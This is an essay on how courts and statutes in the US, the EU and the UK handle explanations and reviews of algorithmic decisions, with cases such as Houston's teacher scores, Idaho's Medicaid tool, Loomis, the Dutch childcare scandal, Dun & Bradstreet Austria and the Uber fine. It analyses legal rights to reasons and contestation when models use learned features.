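*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerns how good an agency's reasons must be. Federal regulators had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because they expected owners to detach the belts, but they had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is implausible.

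The first two of these faults resemble an improper criterion and an omitted circumstance, and both are hard to prove against a learned model. This hurts the challenger more than the agency, because she usually bears the burden of showing that the decision was arbitrary.

*State Farm* works better as a test of the agency's decision to adopt the model than as a test of individual decisions, which are harder to review. A court reviewing the adoption can ask whether officials compared the model with alternatives, tested it on the right people and dealt with known weaknesses. *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) argues that courts cannot evaluate the reasoning of an opaque AI adjudicator the way they now review decisions by administrative law judges, who hear appeals inside agencies. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (2026) observes that scholars who have written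 about how hard it is to enforce reasoned decision-making assumed human decision makers.

### Houston: a secret formula

Courts have ruled on scoring systems, though the best-known cases did not involve learned features. From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score from the software company SAS. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error and placed the teacher in one of five bands, with ratios below −2 in the lowest. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

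In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. SAS treated its equations, source code and assumptions as trade secrets and kept them even from the district, which did not audit the results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with much more access than any teacher would have. A teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction either, because the district said it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores too.

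Under an older rule in that circuit, a public school must tell a teacher the cause of her dismissal in enough detail for her to show any error. The teachers also relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after their urine samples were destroyed. The appeals court held that they were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. Smith agreed that *Banks* applied and let the procedural claim proceed. He wrote that when secret algorithms are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The case settled before trial. The AFT, the national teachers' union, reports that the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

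The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging anyone, but Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. Education Week (2017) reported that the method put teachers of English-language learners and of high-achieving students at risk of lower scores. Due process gave the teachers little help with that complaint, which is about the criterion itself.

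People had decided what the Houston scores would measure. A teacher knew that her score was about growth in test results, but she lacked the data and the formula. Parts of the court's approach would also work for a model with learned features. A district can stop using any model, so dropping the policy would work. The right to an independent check would also work, up to a point. An expert with the stored model and the input can reproduce a network's score. This may be easier than in Houston, because after training each person's score depends only on her own record. But Smith defined an accurate score narrowly, as one that sound software had correctly calculated from the right data by the vendor's own method. The rent agency could prove that its score was accurate in this sense even if nobody knew what coordinate 2 recorded.

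### Idaho: named needs and bad data

Idaho sets an annual budget for the home care of each adult with a developmental disability in one of its Medicaid programs. An assessor ticks boxes about the person's needs and enters the answers in a form with fields such as "Feeding", "Toileting" and "Need for Nursing Services". The software works like the points card, but in dollars. It begins with a constant and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. In one woman's case, the constant was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the figure to $30,167.94 before the other adjustments.

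In July 2011 the state changed the tool's weights, variables and constant, and many budgets fell. According to the legal database Midpage's summary of a later appeal, the notices gave the new amount without explaining why it had gone down. In 2014 Judge Lynn Winmill rejected a revised notice because it did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget" (The Spokesman-Review, *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014). This standard is demanding, because the notice failed even though participants received copies of their completed forms with every field named.

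The obvious way to meet it is to separate changes in the person from changes in the formula. If $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the old and new formulas, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ are last year's and this year's answers, then

$$f_1(x_1) - f_0(x_0) = \big[f_0(x_1) - f_0(x_0)\big] + \big[f_1(x_1) - f_0(x_1)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the new answers, and the second is that of the new formula. Suppose a budget drops from $30,000 to $26,000, and the old formula applied to the new answers gives $29,500. The person's circumstances account for $500 of the cut and the state's revision for $3,500. An agency could do the same subtraction for a learned model if it had kept the old version, and people could use the result to decide whether to dispute their records or the revision. But the agency could not name the factors within each part, which Winmill required. With Idaho's tool, the state could list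 the dollar change for each field.

The data behind the tool were the larger problem. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Winmill wrote for the US District Court for the District of Idaho that the department started with 3,512 records and had to discard about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. The software used 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The department's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The department had once let people review the tool's figures, and 62% of budgets rose after that review, but it had since abolished the process. It had never checked how many people received too little.

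Winmill weighed the *Mathews* factors and held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property. He ordered the department to improve the tool and test it regularly. Programme managers would raise a budget on appeal only if a person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and the managers gave no reasons when they refused. He ordered the state to write a standard, give reasons and make sure that everyone had a competent person to help with an appeal.

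The ruling also addresses secrecy. Part of each assessment came from a copyrighted booklet that the department barred participants from using at hearings. Assessors copied scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interest, and suggested that participants see the relevant pages under a protective order. This helps the affected person more than the Houston remedy, which left the secrets undisclosed. A court could give an expert access to a neural network on similar terms.

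Most of these orders would also work for models that learn their own features. An agency can test any model's budgets against what people turn out to need, publish a standard for appeals and open its records. Human review would work less well, because Idaho's reviewers could compare a budget with a list of named needs, which learned features may not provide. Preparing a case would also cost more. A participant's lawyer could lay out Idaho's budget tool as a list of fields and dollar amounts. Even so, the court found that understanding the tool had been crucial to the participants' arguments, and awarded them $400,234 in fees for four years' work.

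### Loomis: a score with a warning

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to prison had a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, that rated him a high risk for reoffending. Its vendor would not disclose how the tool weighted its inputs. Loomis argued that he could not check whether the score was accurate, that it described groups rather than him, and that it improperly took account of his sex.

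The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that the score came largely from his criminal history and his answers to questions, and that he could check both. It also considered it acceptable for the score to use sex if that made the predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the sentencing judge had relied on his sex. But the court required reports containing such scores to carry written warnings, including that the method is secret and that studies had questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. It also said a score "may not be considered as the determinative factor" in deciding whether someone can safely be supervised in the community (quoted in Huq, *A Right to a Human Decision*, 2020).

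People had therefore chosen the questions and records that COMPAS used, and the obstacle was again secrecy, this time about the weights. The judgment shows how little a court may offer a person when it accepts that secrecy. A warning can accompany any model's output, because it gives the person nothing to dispute. The court's point about checking the inputs would also formally apply to the rent benefit, since the recipient could read through her own transactions. But Loomis could at least object to the use of sex because it was a named factor, which he could not have done if a network had inferred it.

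The complaint about judging individuals by their group remains hard to answer. Bell (2021) writes that computer experts can describe an algorithm's conclusion that people with certain attributes generally warrant some treatment, but cannot claim the algorithm has established that any particular person with those attributes deserves it. This is also true of a points card, but a person can read the card and explain why she is an exception.

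### The Dutch childcare benefits case

In Houston and Idaho the affected people could not check the system, and in the Netherlands even the officials could not. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (August 2026), describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm for most of the 2010s to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. The civil servants who reviewed the flagged claims were not told why a family had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Cofone argues that agencies must still defend the reasoning behind their decisions when they use AI, although AI can make this harder.

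According to the trade site BTW Media, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found a nationality indicator in the risk classification and ruled that the processing was unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator could do this because the indicator was a separate, named feature, unlike a pattern inside an embedding. The parents had little chance to find it themselves. NL Times reported as late as January 2026 that the government had refused to explain to parents why it had labeled them fraudsters.

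The algorithm was only part of the cause. BTW Media points out that selecting a claim for review was a separate step from the final decision. The benefit rules were themselves harsh. DutchNews.nl (2024), reporting on a parliamentary inquiry, describes parents who had to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of the smallest mistakes.

One safeguard would be to bar automated features from ever displacing criteria fixed by law. An agency could then use a score to refer a file to an official, but the official would have to find that the family had failed a condition in the statute, such as paying its share of the childcare costs, and cite the evidence. The parents could contest that finding without knowing anything about the model. This would also solve much of the *Chenery* problem, since the official's finding would be the agency's real reason.

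The rule would not make the selection fair, however. Suppose that 1,000 families have dual nationality and 1,000 do not, and that 10% of each group have made a mistake on their forms. If the model sends half of the first group and 5% of the second for review, officials will find about 50 mistakes in the first group and five in the second. All 55 demands for repayment could be correct under the statute, but families with dual nationality would still be ten times as likely to receive one. The rule also depends on a statute that sets definite conditions. Where the law requires a prediction, such as whether someone is likely to reoffend, officials may have no other criterion to apply.

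### Can a model's prediction count as a reason?

Legal scholars disagree about whether agencies that rely on such models can meet their duty to give reasons. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2023), argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents, and that an inscrutable prediction fails to do this even when it is right. The sociologist Max Weber described modern bureaucracy as part of the "disenchantment" of the world, in which people come to understand more of what governs their lives. Sarid and Ben-Zvi also fear that governments will reverse this process if more of their decisions rest on predictions that nobody can follow.

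Coglianese and Lehr (2019) think existing law can accommodate machine learning. They argue that an agency can satisfy legal demands for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic operation, and that technical advances will make algorithms easier to explain.

The two sides are closer than they first appear. Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that efficiency can outweigh the drawbacks of an unexplained prediction. They also limit their argument to predictions that nobody can verify independently on receiving them. This excludes facial recognition, where a person can compare the two photographs even if the network is opaque. They also exempt some models whose design the agency can explain, such as one that suggests whom to audit for tax, which is close to what Coglianese and Lehr propose. Under this test, the rent agency could use its model to pick files for an official to check,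 but could not decide a case on the score alone.

They still disagree about whether a reason for trusting a system can serve as a reason for a decision about one person. The rent agency might write, "Your deposits in March and April exceeded the income limit." Or it might write, "Our model was right in 92% of test cases, and it flagged you." Both statements could be true, and a court could review either. The second is a decent answer to a *State Farm* challenge to the agency's choice of model. But it gives the recipient no way to show that hers is one of the cases the model gets wrong, so it fails the standard the Houston court applied, which requires that a person learn enough to show any error. Coglianese and Lehr therefore explain much more convincingly how an agency may justify adopting a model than what it owes someone whose benefit it stops.

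Other defenders of automation would hold machines to the same standard as officials. Since *United States v. Morgan* (1941), courts have generally refused to question administrators about their mental processes and have reviewed the reasons they gave instead. On this view, a court has no more need to see inside a network. Human decisions are often poor, too. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites federal figures showing that in 2023 agencies made nearly half of their denials of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice. It also describes a Missouri case in which applicants lost food assistance for missing interviews that an understaffed agency had made almost impossible to schedule. A federal court ordered the agency to improve and monitored its progress.

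This argument is right about the standard of accuracy but weaker on reasons, because an official's stated reason has consequences that a model's score does not. An official who stops a benefit because refunds count as income can face questions about that reading of the law, and will have to apply it to the next claimant or explain why not. If the agency attaches the same sentence to a network's output, the sentence does not affect how the network scores the next claimant. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, raises a related concern about chatbots that can simulate reasoning, which would make such sentences easy to produce.

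Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, would leave the matter largely to judges. By demanding explanations case by case, they can work out what each legal setting needs and give developers an incentive to supply it. The Idaho litigation fits this description quite well, since the judge kept rejecting notices until they explained enough. But Idaho always had an explanation to give, because its tool consisted of named fields and dollar amounts. A judge who orders the rent agency to explain coordinate 2 may find that no one can comply.

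### Calibration and testing in place of reasons

Two further proposals put less weight on explanation. One is a right to a human decision, like the one in EU data protection law, but Huq finds no general justification for it. In one of his examples, public pressure led Flint, Michigan, to give up an effective machine learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and people choosing where to dig then found far fewer. The other proposal is Huq's own, a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

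In statistics, a score $s$ is calibrated if $P(\text{ineligible} \mid s) = s$. Of all the people who score 0.8, 80% are ineligible. The right Huq proposes is broader, since he intends it to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination, but calibration is its statistical core and shows its limits. If the rent agency stops every benefit at a score of 0.8, one in five people with exactly that score will lose money they are entitled to, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. The model would also be calibrated if it ignored everyone's circumstances and gave them all the same score, equal to the overall rate of ineligibility. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom an automated background check wrongly flagged when she applied for housing assistance. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error, which a test of calibration would not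 have done.

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies have a constitutional duty to test their systems before using them. They derive this duty from *Mathews*, because nobody can weigh the risk of a mistaken deprivation if the agency does not know how often its software is wrong. As an example of what can happen without testing, the fraud detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency accused nearly 40,000 people, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Yet the federal lawsuit shrank to four plaintiffs and was largely about the wording of notices. Ho and colleagues think it did not address the more important question of how the agency could have built a better system. They add that individual appeals probably do little to make a whole system more accurate.

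They also show that such testing is practical. In 1978 Congress asked its auditors to check the tax authority's telephone help line, and they found about 87% of answers correct. The tax authority later built its own programme of test calls, and by 2023 reported 90.4% accuracy on questions of tax law. When it tried software that guided staff through a taxpayer's question, early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. But the auditors found that nobody had checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused further funding until there had been more tests. For benefits decisions, an agency therefore has to test the model and its reviewers together, because a model that performs well alone may do harm if reviewers approve whatever it flags.

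Testing has a great advantage here because it doesn't require anyone to know what a learned feature means. In Huang and Grote's terms, though, it mainly serves justification, the question of whether anyone should use the system. It helps with contestability only if the agency reports results in enough detail. Our recipient can't argue anything from a finding that the rent model is wrong about 6% of recipients, but a finding that it is wrong about 30% of people whose employers refund their expenses, a group she knows she belongs to, should be enough to start a review. She would still have to produce evidence of the refund to win.

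Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no case so far has established a general duty to test. The Idaho ruling went further than most by ordering regular tests of a particular tool. The ACLU of Idaho, which helped bring the case, reports that the court appointed a special master in 2024, eight years after the ruling, to speed up its implementation.

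## Statutory rights to an explanation and a review

The applicant who was refused a loan cannot bring a constitutional claim against a private bank, but she may have rights under a statute. EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions and a chance to contest them. US credit law entitles them to the main reasons for a refusal. Both laws are older than models like nuFormer, so courts and regulators have had to work out what they require of complex systems.

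### Solely automated decisions in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

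Article 22 of the GDPR does not list grounds for contesting a decision or state when the company must reverse one. If an applicant's file shows a missed payment that belongs to someone with the same name, Article 16 gives her a clear right to have it corrected. If she objects that a criterion is irrelevant, she has a right to put that view to a reviewer, but the GDPR sets no standard for deciding whether she is right.

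Article 22(4) bars solely automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, with exceptions for explicit consent and substantial public interest. If a points card had an entry for illness, the applicant could object at once. If a network has learned a pattern from payments to clinics and pharmacies, she has the same right to object, but no practical way to show from her own embedding that the pattern exists.

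Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a person refused a loan asked the German agency SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the bank usually couldn't give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The same reasoning should apply to a technology company that sells lenders scores computed from embeddings.

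### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. When CK asked about the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

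An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to court again. The judge appointed an expert to list the minimum that Dun & Bradstreet had to provide, and that list suits a points-based scorecard much better than an embedding.

| Item on the expert's list | Lender with a points card | Lender with an embedding |
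|---|---|---|
| Personal data used | Income, years at the address, card use, missed payments | The raw credit file and bank transactions |
| Formula | A short sum | All the network's parameters, then a weighted sum |
| Value given to her for each factor | For example, −30 for the missed payment | Coordinates such as 1.0, which nobody has defined |
| Ranges of data that receive the same value | Any bands on the card, such as a range of incomes worth 40 points | The ranges into which a program sorts amounts before the network receives them |

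The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, but it did not adopt the list above as its standard. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and the company must provide the explanation even if its calculations are complex.

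This rules out some of the least useful responses to our applicant. A lender would breach the GDPR if it sent her only the four coordinates and their weights, even though these fully describe the last step of its calculation. It would also breach the GDPR if it told her that its network was too complicated to explain.

It is less clear what the lender should send instead. It can easily describe the procedure. For example, it might write that it converts her recent transactions and credit file into numbers, using a network trained on customers who did and did not pay late, and refuses anyone who scores below zero. This would be accurate and would tell her which data the lender used, but every other applicant could receive the same letter. The principles are harder to describe, because the guidelines the Court cites call for the rationale behind a decision or the criteria relied on. A lender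 with learned features can state the aim of its model, which is to predict late payment, but it has no list of criteria to disclose.

The Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), is slightly more demanding than the corresponding passage of the judgment. It states that the person must understand which data the company used and "how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the judgment describes a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result, so a list of data sources alone would not be enough.

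The Court did suggest one form of explanation that works for a learned model, saying that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Our lender could tell the applicant that, without the missed payment, her score would have been 0.32 instead of −0.60 and she would have got the loan. The lender can establish this by running the model with and without the missed payment, even if nobody knows what coordinate 2 records. The explanation also gives her a ground of appeal, because the payment isn't hers.

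But the lender chooses which change to report. If her file contains 150 transactions, there are 150 ways to leave out one, 11,175 ways to leave out two and 551,300 ways to leave out three. Many of these changes might reverse the refusal. The lender could report that she would have been approved if she had not paid for a hotel in March, which is also true but gives her no reason to suspect an error in her credit file. The judgment contains no rule for choosing between the two statements, so a lender that wanted to avoid disputes could comply with the Court's suggestion and still tell her nothing she could use.

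### Checking the explanation

Because the Court's test includes the word "actually", an explanation must be faithful to what the model did. A lender that sends a plausible but inaccurate account breaches the GDPR. In CK's case, the Court held that if Dun & Bradstreet had used a different profile from the one it disclosed, it had to explain the difference between the two results.

The Austrian judge had asked whether the person must also be able to verify the explanation herself. The Court let her check the accuracy of her personal data, under the general right of access in Article 15, but did not give her a right to the list of other people's scores that the expert had proposed. If an explanation involves other people's data, the company must show the data to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

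The same procedure applies to trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when disclosure would reveal a business secret. The Court held that a country cannot decide the matter in advance. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This is better for the affected person than the outcome in Houston, where the court would have left the vendor's secrets intact, and it lets somebody other than the company examine the model.

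Secrecy was the main obstacle for CK, because Dun & Bradstreet presumably knew its factors. But with an embedding, a judge could read every parameter and still be unable to name the criterion that counted against the applicant. Access would still let the judge have an expert run the model, confirm the lender's statement about the missed payment, and look for other changes that the lender left out. It could also help with a complaint about unequal treatment, since an expert working for the court could compare many applicants' scores without disclosing their files to the person complaining.

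Within two weeks, the judgment prompted the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), to write to the trade association for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring. But the Court left it to national judges to decide whether a particular explanation is good enough, and did not deal with systems whose factors have no names.

### The fine on Uber

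In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers rated them poorly. Drivers with persistently low ratings lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had given drivers less information about automated decisions than Article 13 requires. The penalty did not depend on how well anyone explained a model.

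The case concerned events from 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case, and its account, *Automated decisions* (2026), attributes the finding to "the complete absence of human intervention". The same complaints had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

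Uber disputes much of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling (2026) reports that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent ones. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of the company's annual turnover. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final decision.

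The reasons for the suspensions could be stated in ordinary words. A driver who learned that Uber suspected her of taking a needless detour could have replied that the road was closed. But the drivers lacked proper notice and a person who would consider their replies. A regulator can enforce the duties to provide both against a company whose model uses learned features, without having to understand those features.

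The fine also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer instead of improving their explanations. If a loan officer actually considers each case, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Article 22 stops applying. The right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) is also tied to solely automated decisions, although the words "at least in those cases" make this debatable. An applicant whose case gets a human reviewer could therefore lose her clearest right to know how the model scored her.

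### The AI Act and the omnibus changes

Two newer EU laws partly close this gap. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules were set to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a borrower that involves automated processing, even if a person takes the final decision. The borrower may ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, and for a review of the decision. She no longer has to show that the process was fully automated, but the lender still faces the problem of describing the logic of learned features.

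The other law is the EU's AI Act, which covers more than credit. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an annotated text of the provision, sets out a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on output from a high-risk AI system. The Act's list of such systems includes those used to judge creditworthiness, select job applicants and decide on public benefits. A person who considers that the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

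A lender could explain the system's role without explaining how the model works internally. It could write that a loan officer sees the score and may depart from it, but did not do so in this case. This would help an applicant who wants to know whether anyone considered her employer's refund. The text of Article 86 is less clear about what the "main elements" include. If the low score counts as an element, the lender can simply name it. If the phrase also covers whatever produced the score, the lender has the same difficulty as under the GDPR.

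The date the right takes effect is also uncertain. Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and changed the timetable. According to National Law Review, obligations for listed systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, now begin on 2 December 2027.

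Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed obligations. Under the amended Article 113, which sets the start dates, it appears to have applied since August 2026. But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is largely postponed. A lender can therefore argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody has a right under Article 86 before then. An applicant could answer that the legislature postponed the duties of developers and users but not her right, and a court may have to decide.

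The European Commission proposed separate changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, had apparently dropped the change to Article 22. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the GDPR and AI proposals had "diverged sharply" after negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI part in May. Unless the GDPR proposal becomes law with a new Article 22, the existing prohibition and the Court's judgments stand.

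### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Unless sensitive data is used, companies may now rely on any lawful basis for solely automated decisions with significant effects, except a new basis for certain recognised public interests. They must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

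Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. The rules would therefore still apply to a lender whose loan officer approves whatever the model recommends. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. For learned features, the change makes it less important whether a company may automate a decision and more important whether a person can contest it afterwards, which requires having something to dispute. Judgments like *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* do not bind British courts, though judges may take them into account.

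### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A borrower who is refused credit in the United States has no general right to a human review, but she has a long-standing right to reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to send an adverse action notice when it turns down an application. In the notice, the lender must state its reasons or tell her how to request them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot tell her only that she failed to reach the required score.

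The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, issued policy statements in 2022 and 2023 on how this duty applies to complex models. Under the earlier one, Circular 2022-03, a lender could not excuse a poor notice by saying its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). The Court of Justice reached the same position three years later.

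The later one was the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Regulation B's sample form lists common reasons, and lenders had been tempted to tick the closest one. The circular explained that this is unlawful if the closest reason is not the real one. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, a notice citing "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that people in that profession tend to earn less. The circular treated spending data similarly. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods she bought.

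These examples come close to the problem of learned features, but in them the lender knows which factor the model used. In a model like nuFormer, a payment to a bar might lower one person's score and make no difference to another's. A lender that writes "payments to bars" names a real input but may misdescribe the feature the model learned.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". An applicant can recognise the factors that a points card scores, but not the coordinates of an embedding. A lender that has to write a notice for our applicant could try any of the following.

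| Reason in the notice | Under Regulation B | Under the GDPR | What she could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low." | Expressly insufficient | Insufficient, since it does not identify her data | Nothing |
| "Coordinate 2 reduced your score." | Accurate, but hardly a specific reason | Not intelligible | Nothing |
| "Your spending is unstable." | Lawful only if the model really scored this, and probably too vague | Lawful only if the lender actually applied this principle | Very little, because "unstable" has no definition |
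| "Your file shows a missed payment in May. Without it, we would have approved you." | Probably sufficient if this was a principal reason | Close to what the Court suggested | The payment, which is her namesake's |

The last notice is clearly the best, but the lender must still decide which reasons are "principal", a problem the GDPR judgment avoids. Removing the missed payment raises her score by 0.92. Suppose that removing the hotel bill raises it by 0.70. Either change would reverse the refusal, so the lender should probably report both. If removing both raises the score by only 1.00, their effects overlap, and adding them doesn't show how much of the refusal each one caused. A lender needs a method of ranking its reasons, and different methods can produce different notices.

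A lender must name the factor, but according to the circular, it need not explain how the factor relates to the decision. If a lender managed to label a learned feature "buys groceries late in the month", it could put that label in the notice without giving any evidence that such people default more often. The notice would then not help the applicant argue that the feature is an improper criterion.

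A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps with factual errors. Anyone who turns a person down because of a credit report, whether a lender, employer, landlord or insurer, must tell her which agency supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the decision used a credit score, she must also receive the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Our applicant could find her namesake's missed payment even if the lender never worked out what its embedding meant. She would still have to apply again or persuade the lender to reconsider, because the lender does not have to rerun its model when the report is corrected.

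### The withdrawal of the circulars

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its online list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", because the Bureau was still reviewing what to keep.

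The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it survived the withdrawal of the circulars, which had never bound lenders or courts. Much of Circular 2023-03 quotes the regulation and its official commentary, including the rule against ticking the closest reason on the form. The withdrawal removed the Bureau's own application of those rules to algorithms, such as its views on the applicant's profession and on "purchasing history". Those examples are the most useful part for anyone challenging a learned model, because the regulation's examples concern traditional factors like bank references.

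Borrowers' lawyers can still make the same arguments. NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the withdrawal notice did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents. A judge may find the reasoning of Circular 2023-03 persuasive on its merits.

Regulation B has also changed, through an amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal for the amendment dealt mainly with disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The proposal would have removed that doctrine from the regulation, and did not concern adverse action notices. For learned features, removing the doctrine could matter more than the loss of the circulars. An applicant who suspects that a network has learned to recognise marital status has to rely on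 statistics about many applicants, and those statistics help her less if she must also prove that the lender intended the difference.

### California and Colorado

Some US states are introducing broader rights that resemble the European ones. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They are likely to matter more to a rejected job applicant than to our borrower, because the state's privacy statute exempts much of the personal data that banks handle under federal financial law.

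Under the California rules, a business must tell people beforehand that it will use the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. If someone asks afterwards, the business must tell her the outcome and give her enough information about the logic to understand how the technology processed her personal information to produce its output. The business may withhold trade secrets. If a system learns its own features from video interviews, for example, an employer could describe the data and disclose the score but would struggle to explain how the data led to the score.

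Under one of the exceptions, a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets the person appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the decision and must consider the information the person submits. The job applicant could then send evidence that the recording was faulty, or that she has a disability that affects her speech, without knowing what the model had learned. The appeal lets her raise a wrong fact or an omitted circumstance, but she would find it much harder to argue that a criterion was improper, because neither she nor the reviewer could say what the criterion was.

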